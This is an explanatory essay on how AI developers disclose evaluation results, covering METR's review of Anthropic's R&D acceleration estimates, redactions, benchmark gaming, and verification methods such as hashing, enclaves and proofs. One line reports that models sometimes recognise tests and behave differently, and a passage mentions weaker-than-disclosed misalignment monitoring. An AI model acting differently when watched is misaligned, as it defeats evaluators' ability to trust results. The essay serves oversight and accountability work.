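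On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, it said it would change the framework that contains the threshold. Most of that framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI still judged Astra by the existing version, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold. The next version could still be more lenient, but OpenAI did not use a new definition to avoid this result.

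If a threshold is vague enough, a company has no need to move it, because it could honestly conclude either that the threshold had been crossed or that it hadn't. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that one of OpenAI's indicators requires progress between generations of models to be five times as fast for "several months", but that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement or said how many months it means. The post also says that self-improvement was the only risk category in the GPT-5.5 card that no outside evaluator had tested.

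### Publishing everything in 244 pages

The card for Opus 4.8 is 244 pages long, and the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which followed within two weeks, is 319. At two minutes a page, reading both would take almost 19 hours. Most people will read the summary, so their estimate of the model's abilities will depend on which results the developer puts there.

Opus 4.8 beat Mythos on two biology tests. Anthropic published the results and gave reasons for discounting them, but readers can see why they matter only by connecting them with Anthropic's explanation for not running more tests. A customer who looked up just the RNA score would have no reason to see it as evidence against that decision.

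Length is less of an obstacle now that readers can ask an AI model to search a card, but such searches work best when readers already know what to look for. A developer could help by starting its card with one page on the results that fit its conclusions least well, why it discounted them and where to find the details. Its staff will usually have argued about these results already, so the page should be quick to write.

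The developer would still choose what went on that page. Outside reviewers could choose instead, or each team that ran a test could nominate the result that worried it most. Neither arrangement guarantees that the most important result will appear, but leaving it out would at least require a decision that someone might later have to defend.

### When nobody is trying to mislead

Publishing a test can make it less useful, because developers start training their models to do well on it. Singh and colleagues studied this using conversations from the Arena website and ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions in the style of those on the site. As they increased the share of Arena data in a model's extra training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The training brought only limited gains on other tasks.

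Arena objected that an AI model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result may not apply to contests in which people vote. This is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect. But companies receive real conversations when Arena tests their models, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of these conversations. A company might use this data only to learn what people want from a chatbot. Its Arena score would still rise faster than its model's general ability, even if the model had seen none of the questions voters would later ask.

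Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently from how they would in ordinary use.

### Does a duty to disclose discourage testing?

If developers have to publish what they find, they may decide not to test. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that a test will reveal a dangerous ability, and that publishing this would force a delay costing $50 million. Running the test then has an expected cost of $10 million, which the company can avoid by skipping it.

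The worry that a duty to publish every score would discourage testing is most convincing for exploratory tests of dangerous abilities, which a company may have little commercial reason to run. It is less convincing for tests that help the company improve or sell its model. Meta tested 27 variants on Arena without a legal duty to do so. If it had been required to publish every score, it might have tested fewer, but readers would have lost little because they never saw the other scores.

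Legislators could respond by requiring a minimum set of tests, so that skipping them would break the rules. *Attaching requirements to model releases has serious downsides* describes releases as a natural time to require disclosure, because companies already test models and publish model cards then. However, such a rule wouldn't cover internal models.

A minimum set of required tests also has to change as models improve. If it covers only well-known dangers, developers can still avoid looking for new ones. If it names tests without specifying how much effort is required, a developer can comply with one attempt and a basic prompt. The rules would therefore need to set minimum budgets and numbers of attempts, and these would need frequent updates.

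Another approach is to penalize companies for not knowing whether their models are safe. Suppose the company in the example faces the $50 million delay unless it can show that its model is safe. Testing now has an 80% chance of avoiding the delay, which is worth $40 million, so the company has a strong reason to test. OpenAI did something like this to itself in August, when it restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level. But a company with $50 million at stake also has a strong reason to make the test easy to pass, so this approach depends even more on evidence that the testers tried hard.

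One developer's disclosure can also lead its rivals to publish less. Critics could attack Anthropic's new weapons threshold in detail because the company had published a marked-up copy of the changes and a dated explanation. As long as such records are voluntary, the most open developers will tend to attract the most detailed criticism.

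## What happened when outsiders checked a developer's own estimate?

Critics of a system card usually have only the information the developer chose to include. In 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit, compare some of Anthropic's published claims with private data. METR spent the most time on how fast Anthropic's models are improving and how much of that pace comes from AI doing the research. Its conclusion was less reassuring than the one Anthropic had published in August, but Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence from the public version.

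### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company can meet it in two ways. It could build a model that can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic thinks Mythos 5.2 is not close to doing. Or it could "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years at the baseline pace.

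The baseline is hard to pin down. Anthropic compares the current pace with both the pace it would expect if AI contributed little to its research and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a doubling that came only from hiring more people or buying more chips would not count. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

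Anthropic measures the pace of AI progress with the AECI, its capability index. An analyst plots each model's score against its date, picks the month when the trend may have changed, fits one straight line to the models before that month and another to those after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. If the index rose 13.6 points a year before October 2025 and 25.8 points a year afterwards, the ratio is 1.9. A badly anchored scale does not affect this ratio, but a different turning point or set of models can change it a lot. The ratio shows only that progress got faster, so Anthropic needs other evidence to decide whether AI was the cause.

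### How the estimate reached 1.9

In April, Mythos Preview scored well above Anthropic's earlier trend. Anthropic attributed the jump to advances by human researchers. In its next system card, for Opus 4.7, it put the earlier trend at 13.6 points a year, based on eight models. A single model scoring above a trend based on eight others is weak evidence of a lasting change.

By the autumn, Anthropic was reporting a faster trend. It put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the Opus 5.5 card, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and at about 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card. On 5 November, METR published an estimate of 1.9 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic reported almost the same figure in the Mythos 5.2 card.

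| Where the estimate appeared | Speed-up | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview card, April | 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the turning point | – |
| Opus 5.5 card | At least 1.5 | – |
| Haiku 5.5 card | 1.7 | – |
| METR, 5 November | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Mythos 5.2 card, 9 November | 1.88 | 1.62 to 2.28 |

Someone who followed only the autumn figures might think that progress had sped up sharply within a few weeks. But METR's figure was higher than the Haiku card's because METR included models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. METR knew the three recent ones as Models 2, 3 and 4. The last of them finished training in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

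A single recent model can change the estimated speedup. Suppose the earlier trend was 13.6 points a year, and three released models, from months 0, 4 and 8, lie on a new trend of 23.1 points a year, which is 1.7 times as fast. The analyst then adds an internal model from month 12. The ratio stays at 1.7 if that model lies on the new trend line, but rises to 1.9 if it scores three points above it. Three points is less than the margin of error on Anthropic's score for Mythos 5, about four points either way.

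The ratio also depends on how the analyst dates the internal model. Suppose the model scores exactly what the line predicts for month 12, when Anthropic will release it. Plotting it at month 10, when its training ended, is enough to raise the ratio from 1.7 to almost 2. A fair comparison therefore has to date released and unreleased models by the same rule.

Unreleased models are still worth including because they help to distinguish a single jump from a faster trend. If Mythos Preview was a single jump, later models should follow a higher line parallel to the old one. If progress has sped up, they should rise further and further above the old line. Mowshowitz thinks the released models alone could fit a single jump, but that the released and internal models together could not.

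### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February risk report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The model did too well on most of the automated tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. That spring, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

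The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was zero, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the risk was very low.

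METR also thought that the survey might nudge people towards reassuring answers. The survey's title referred to the safety level that Anthropic was deciding whether to rule out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five employees at first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic asked them what they meant, and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

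METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic had no similar conversations with employees who gave reassuring answers, some of whom might also have misread the question or changed their minds. The follow-up could therefore only make the model look less capable.

The question itself had a more basic problem. METR pointed out that ruling out full automation does not rule out a large acceleration in progress. An AI system that ran every experiment and analysed every result could greatly speed up progress even if people still chose what to study. This kind of acceleration became the main issue six months later.

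METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the lack of any credible report that the model had automated an important field of research during months of public use. Anthropic's estimate was probably right, but the risk report alone gave readers poor grounds for believing it.

### Why METR published two versions

Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of the five people it contacted never answered the question directly. After METR pointed this out, Anthropic planned to correct its report, so METR wrote one review of the report as it stood and another that accounted for the expected corrections. METR recommended that people read the original.

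If METR had published only its original review, the review would soon have been criticising a sentence that no longer existed. The updated review drops one significant objection and one minor one, and mentions the miscounted answer only in a footnote and an appendix, where a hurried reader could miss it. Its main conclusion is unchanged because correcting the count did not address the problems with the survey itself.

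The arrangement had two weaknesses. First, the reviews were slow. METR began on 6 March and sent Anthropic the finished reviews on 27 April, after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which the reviews did not cover. Second, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it didn't, and it removed nothing from the text.

A veto would normally create the problem Dye described, in which outsiders can't tell a hidden result from one that never existed. But Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the risk report, so people would have known to ask why if no review had appeared.

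### When "less than 2" meant 1.97

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR saw a private version that was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

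METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement of "less than two" was therefore accurate for that indicator. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and this seems right, because at 1.97 times the old pace Anthropic would make two years' progress in a year and about six days.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not. The two organisations disagreed more about how confident Anthropic should have sounded in public than about whether the models had crossed the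 threshold.

METR had found a similar gap in October, when it reviewed another section of the August report. That section covered misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developer did not intend. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* introduces the review as questioning Anthropic's methods but affirming that the risk is low. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

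In both of these cases, the private material was more worrying than the public version, but that isn't always so. In the spring, Anthropic had sent METR information about Opus 4.6's index scores, its typical mistakes and how employees used it, and this made the risk look lower.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's November assessment went much further than its reviews of the risk reports. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff studied data from inside the company. Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of what it received, which included:

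- benchmark and AECI scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers
- records of training methods, efficiency and computing power
- staff numbers, and which employees had contributed to which advances
- surveys of how much AI helped each team
- counts of code written and money spent on running AI agents
- internal documents about research that AI had done on its own.

METR also interviewed about 15 important staff members. The two sides had agreed on the topics in advance and excluded particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant information. Two employees who specialised in measuring the acceleration met with METR often, collected data and did some of the analysis.

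This access let METR examine an index that other outsiders can't recompute. But much of the evidence came from Anthropic's own tests and records, so METR was better placed to catch errors in the analysis than errors in the scores. It also relied heavily on Anthropic's specialists to explain the data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year, but it was not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learnt more.

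The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around the benchmark estimate covers only the statistical uncertainty in the slopes. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is its overall judgement, which also allows for the possibility that the benchmarks are misleading. Some early accounts gave the plausible range as 1.5 to 2.5, either because METR later changed it or because they confused it with the statistical interval, which is easy to do. Confusion is at least as likely, since Infobae reported 1.3 to 3 on 6 November, the day after publication, and METR would have had to make any change very quickly. If METR did change the range, anyone who had quoted 1.5 to 2.5 would need a dated note to find out.

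### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's warning that this figure was uncertain. If the pace has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, then without AI Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace. Its current pace would therefore be about 1.7 times what it would be without AI.

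Readers need to know which of the two baselines in Anthropic's policy the company used. On these figures, it would have doubled its pace compared with its own past, but not compared with what it could now achieve without AI. The policy requires only that AI account for a substantial part of the doubling, so Anthropic could still reasonably decide that it had met the threshold.

The public evidence that AI caused the acceleration is fairly thin. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the faster trend began around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code on its own for hours. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but would not easily explain why it lasted. METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

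Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers, and because finishing one kind of task 12 times as fast does not make the whole company progress 12 times as fast.

Before METR's assessment, outsiders had only the figures Anthropic chose to publish. One was that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, used this figure to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, which nobody outside Anthropic could check. Other people at METR disagreed with the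 conclusion. Even if the estimate was right, doubling researchers' output would not necessarily double the pace of progress.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

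In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR acknowledged that the hidden evidence meant "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and members of METR's team disagreed about it. Another expert who saw the same data might have estimated the speed-up at 1.4 or 2.5, and readers have no way to judge which expert to believe.

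Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions the same day. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, and said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

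McCandlish's argument is strong for training methods and promising lines of research, but weaker for summary figures. Anthropic let METR publish the 1.97 figure in November, so the company presumably did not consider the figure dangerous by then. It could probably have given the same number in August instead of saying "not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic also had reasons to care how the findings looked, though it isn't obvious whether it would have preferred a high estimate or a low one. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may welcome a company that is improving its products twice as fast. But in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down.

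METR's funding and its team's earlier expectations make its judgement easier to accept. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so they had to be persuaded by the data. METR would like to keep working inside AI companies, which might discourage it from offending them, but it still found that the public August report had understated the acceleration.

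### Does the doubling hold up?

METR repeated its benchmark analysis with different statistical methods, different benchmarks and some models left out. Rodriguez reports that nearly every version still showed progress at around twice the old pace. These checks make it less likely that the result depends on one odd score, such as the internal model's in the example above, but they don't test whether the index as a whole measures the right thing.

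The philosopher Toby Ord argued that a one-time jump in the index had been mistaken for a trend. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs often bring such jumps. Allowing for this, Ord estimated that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The earlier trend was 13.6 points a year, so the difference between 1.9 and 1.4 times that rate is 6.8 points after one year. Anthropic had placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier trend, so a jump of roughly the size needed to explain the difference is plausible.

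The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic had not redacted. METR has also said that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That may be a good answer to Ord, but outsiders can't test it without seeing that evidence, so critics have argued mostly about the evidence that METR relied on least.

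Anthropic's progress has sped up less relative to rivals' models than relative to its own past. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up after a slow start, or that its models might have been less closely tuned to the benchmarks. If the early rate was unusually low, dividing by it would exaggerate the acceleration. For example, if the index had risen by 16 points a year in a more typical period, the current rate of 25.8 points a year would be 1.6 times as fast, not 1.9.

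The AECI also mainly covers tasks whose answers testers can check, so it may overstate AI's progress on messier work. But it can also understate progress, as METR noted that scores on mathematics benchmarks had not started rising much faster while AI was solving famous open problems.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but was convinced by an analysis of public data. Readers therefore don't have to rely entirely on METR for the doubling, though they mostly do for the estimate of how much AI contributed.

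### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic changed its position over 15 days in successive versions of the filing for its stock market listing. On 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, it said that it had met the threshold.

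The final version relied on what Anthropic expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. There are good reasons to consider expectations. Benchmarks measure finished models, so they show an acceleration only after the research behind it is done, and a company that waited for proof would take precautions too late.

But a forecast is much harder than a score for outsiders to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen some of the company's forecasts but could not discuss them. Anthropic thus moved from an estimate that METR had examined to one that rests partly on evidence the public has not seen.

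McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic also said that it would publish more soon. As of 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Neither promise included a date, so readers can't tell when the analysis would be overdue. When it appears, the forecasts will be the most useful part, because readers could compare them with the models' actual scores a few months later.

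## What makes disclosed results hard to fake?

Almost nobody outside Anthropic will see what METR saw there, so readers have to trust either the developer or someone the developer gave access to. Methods from medicine and cryptography can reduce how much trust readers need. A developer could prove that it wrote its plan before it had results, that nobody has edited a file since a certain date, or that a particular model produced a particular score. A developer that proves one of these can still mislead readers about the others.

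### What happened when medicine registered its trials

Drug trials used to have much the same problem as AI tests. Researchers could measure blood pressure, heart attacks and deaths, and decide afterwards which to treat as the main result. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers name a trial's main outcome in advance.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 were registered before publication, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. The 25 trials published in 2000 or later were all registered, and only two (8%) found a benefit.

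Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to pick the main outcome afterwards, nearly half of the trials might have reported a success.

Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall. Ordinary heart care was improving, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Either change could also have contributed. But the earlier and later trials used placebos about equally often, and drug companies helped support nearly all the later ones, so neither tougher comparisons nor a loss of industry money explains the fall.

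But registering a plan doesn't ensure that researchers follow it. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared the original plans with the results of every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that their authors should have declared. The authors correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 365 new outcomes without saying they were new.

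The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The five journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received, although all five had endorsed the reporting rules the trials had broken. A registry therefore lets readers catch a switched outcome, but someone has to compare the paper with its registry entry, and someone has to publish the comparison.

### What an AI developer could register

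A clinical trial takes years and involves hospitals and patients, so it is hard to run one in secret and register it afterwards. An AI developer, however, can run many benchmarks in an afternoon and register its plan after seeing the scores. Major journals can also refuse to publish unregistered trials, but a developer can publish its results in its own launch post without a journal's approval.

A developer can get around the timing problem by registering its plan before the model is finished. A plan dated two months before training ends can't depend on the finished model's scores, though the developer may have learnt a lot from earlier snapshots. In the plan, the developer could also commit to reporting the model's first result on questions that outsiders haven't written yet.

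It makes more sense for a developer to register its procedure for choosing prompts than the prompts themselves, because fixing every prompt in advance would produce poor elicitation. The developer could commit to tuning its prompts on 70% of the questions, using no more than a stated limit of computing power, and reporting the first run on the other 30%. It could also state what result would change its conclusion. Anthropic's thresholds for its expert reviewers' ratings would have been much more convincing if it had recorded them in a file verifiably dated before the review.

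Someone would still need to compare plans with reports. Goldacre's team took one to seven hours to check each trial. At that rate, checking a system card with 40 tests would take 40 to 280 hours, which a government institute or a large customer could manage.

### Sealing a plan without publishing it

Some plans can't go into a public registry because they contain secret test questions. A cryptographic commitment lets a developer lock in such a plan, for example one containing 400 secret biology questions, without revealing it.

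1. The company puts the questions, the grading program and the plan into one file. The plan specifies five attempts per question, an average score and no exclusions. The company also adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through a public formula such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a fingerprint of 64 characters, known as a hash. Suppose this one begins 9f3a.
3. On 1 March, it publishes the fingerprint somewhere it can't later edit.
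4. It runs the test and reports the score on 1 April.
5. It gives the file to a government institute, which recomputes the fingerprint and checks that it matches the one from March.

If the company had quietly dropped 20 questions on which its model did badly, the new file's fingerprint would look nothing like the old one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. The random number prevents people from guessing the contents of a short plan. Without it, if a file contained only a pass mark, written as a whole percentage, anyone could compute all 101 possible fingerprints and see which one matched.

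A company can also commit to many questions and reveal only a few of them. It makes a fingerprint of each question, combines the fingerprints in pairs, makes a fingerprint of each pair, and repeats the pairing until one fingerprint is left. To prove that a question was in an original set of 1,024, the company needs to show only that question and ten fingerprints.

An append-only log applies the same idea to a series of records. Each entry includes the previous entry's fingerprint, so if someone edits entry 40, entry 41 no longer matches it. The owner could rewrite everything from entry 40 onwards, but anyone who had saved the latest entry's fingerprint would notice. This protection depends on outsiders saving fingerprints and comparing them with each other, because the owner could show different versions of the log to different people.

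A log also helps expose selective disclosure. If a developer seals ten plans and opens only one, readers can see the other nine and assume that those tests went badly. But they can't conclude anything about a test the developer never entered, which is the biggest weakness of both logs and registries. Medicine still has this problem. *Registration of published randomized trials* combined eight studies of trials that began enrolling patients after 2005, when many major journals already required registration for publication, and estimated that only about 65% of the trials were registered.

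Developers could make test runs harder to omit by having their testing software automatically log each run before it starts. An auditor could compare the log with the company's computing records. If the log accounted for 8,000 hours of processor time and the records showed 11,000 hours of testing, the company would have to explain the other 3,000. An employee could still hide a test by labeling it as debugging, but would have to mislabel every test they wanted to hide.

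### Proving that the run took place

A sealed plan doesn't show that the company followed it. The company could run the promised 400 questions, get 61%, and report 68% in the system card.

Secure hardware can prevent this. Some processors have a protected area, called a secure enclave, which encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read or change it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. The chip uses this key to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running, producing a signed statement called an attestation. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates.

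Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a complete system of this kind in *Attestable Audits* (2025). An evaluator sends encrypted questions and a test program into the enclave, and the developer sends its encrypted model. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the score to the fingerprints of the model, the program and the questions. The statement goes into a public log. Customers can later ask for an attestation that the model answering them has the same fingerprint as the one in the log. With a system like this, anyone could have discovered that the Llama 4 Maverick Meta released was not the model that scored 1,417.

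The prototype was slow because its enclave had no graphics processor. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and produced fewer than two tokens a second. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as running on an ordinary graphics processor. Nearly all of the extra cost came from the lack of a graphics processor, since the enclave itself only roughly doubled the cost. Compression also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge benchmark from 58.9% to 51.4%, so the attested score was for a noticeably weaker model than the original.

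Newer graphics processors have their own enclaves, which avoid most of this slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that protection slowed well-configured systems by about 1–3% and badly configured ones by 30–40%. A model with 229 billion parameters, running on four chips, slowed by about 1.5%. Asad and Grunseid work for a company in the confidential computing business, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection could withstand an attack. They also ran each model on a single machine, while the largest models need several.

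In August 2026, Google tried double-blind evaluation on one of its commercial models. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how the nonprofit AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with safety prompts that no model had processed before. Google couldn't see the prompts, and AVERI couldn't see the model's parameters. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. An earlier trial, in 2024, used only public material, including the old model GPT-2, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software for both trials.

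The computing overhead was small, under 5% according to a figure from the chip's manufacturer that Trask and colleagues cite. Legal agreements and code review took much more effort, and both will have to become much faster if the exercise is to be repeated for every new model.

The design relies on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not working together to cheat. In this pilot, the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model and verified the attestation. Some of Google's software was too difficult to open for inspection, and AVERI accepted this. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), writing for Google in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that its staff "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That is probably true, but a sceptic would want the same test repeated in a rival's data centre.

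The pilot also produced no public score. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI sent its findings to Google in confidence. The technology protected the questions and the model, but it did not change who decided whether to publish the findings.

An enclave can also show that a secret model is the one that received a published score. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes running the model on open-source server software. The server would report the loaded model's fingerprint, and a certificate would show the score of the model with that fingerprint.

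### Proofs that need no trusted chip

If a manufacturer's secret keys leak, its attestations can no longer be trusted. A mathematical proof of the computation avoids this risk. The developer publishes a commitment to its model's parameters, then produces a proof for each answer that the committed model gives that answer to that question. Anyone can check the proof without having the model. If the proof also reveals nothing about the parameters, it is a zero-knowledge proof. A developer could prove a whole benchmark score by proving every answer and letting others check the grading.

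A few years ago, such proofs were practical only for small models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a 4,096-token run of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, at a cost of 6.4 cents. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. At that price, proving one answer of this length to each of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam would cost about $160.

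But Anthropic allowed its model up to a million tokens per question on that exam when the model had tools, and the longest run Solberg proved was 16,384 tokens. If every answer used the full million, the proofs would cost at least $39,000. They would also cover only the model's own calculations, not whether the web pages it read were real or had answers planted in them.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's parameters, so they suit models whose parameters are already public. Anthropic has built a zero-knowledge system called FlashProve. Solberg says it proves runs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. FlashProve works on stretches of 1,024 tokens and by default checks only the token that follows. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) puts FlashProve's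 proving time at 71 to 93 times what the model normally needs to read the same text.

Both systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole numbers, because ordinary computer arithmetic can give slightly different results each time. In Solberg's test, the whole-number version chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. For two other models, the whole-number versions scored within two points of the originals on two standard benchmarks, so the difference may not matter much for a benchmark score. But the proof applies to the whole-number version, so a developer should report how far it differs from the original.

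| System | Largest model described here | Extra cost or time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave without a graphics processor, Schnabl and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | About 48 times the cost | Compressed model |
| Enclave with a graphics processor, Trask and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Under 5%, a cited figure | Google helped to verify its own test |
| Enclave across several chips, Asad and Grunseid | 229 billion parameters | About 1.5–3% | Security not tested |
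| Sable, Solberg | 32 billion parameters | 41–50 times the running time | Would eventually leak secret parameters |
| FlashProve, as Solberg and Song describe it | About 400 billion parameters | 71–93 times the reading time | Short stretches of text |

For now, enclaves are more practical for testing the largest models. Proofs make sense where nobody will trust the chip manufacturer, as might happen between rival governments.

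Neither method shows that the test was good. An attested run could have proved that Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup on the kernel test, but readers still would not have known that a better scaffold more than doubled the result. A developer could also attest ten runs and publish only the best, so readers would also need a log showing the other nine.

### Reruns and random checks

Repeating the test is a much simpler way to check a score. If a developer claims 80% and an outsider gets 65% on 100 randomly chosen questions, the gap is more than three times what chance would normally produce. But 100 questions are too few to detect a three-point exaggeration, and outsiders can only rerun tests on models they can use.

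Outsiders can also hold the test questions, as Epoch AI does for part of FrontierMath. But unless the test runs in an enclave, the developer's computers receive the questions, and outsiders depend on the developer's promise not to keep them. Anthropic says it stores nothing under the settings that outside evaluators use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

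An auditor who can't repeat a whole test can check a random sample of its records. Suppose a developer has saved 10,000 answers with their grades and altered 5% of them. If the auditor checks 60 at random, the chance that all of them are unaltered is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered record. Checking 60 would work almost as well on a million records if the same share were altered.

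To add five points to its score, a developer would have to change at least 5% of its answers from wrong to right, and an auditor who checked 60 answers would probably catch it. To add one point, the developer could change just 1% of its answers. The auditor would then have only a 45% chance of catching it with 60 checks, and would need about 300 checks for a 95% chance.

A higher chance of detection greatly reduces the penalty needed to deter lying. For a false claim worth $10 million, the required penalty falls from $200 million at a 5% chance of detection to about $10.5 million at 95%.

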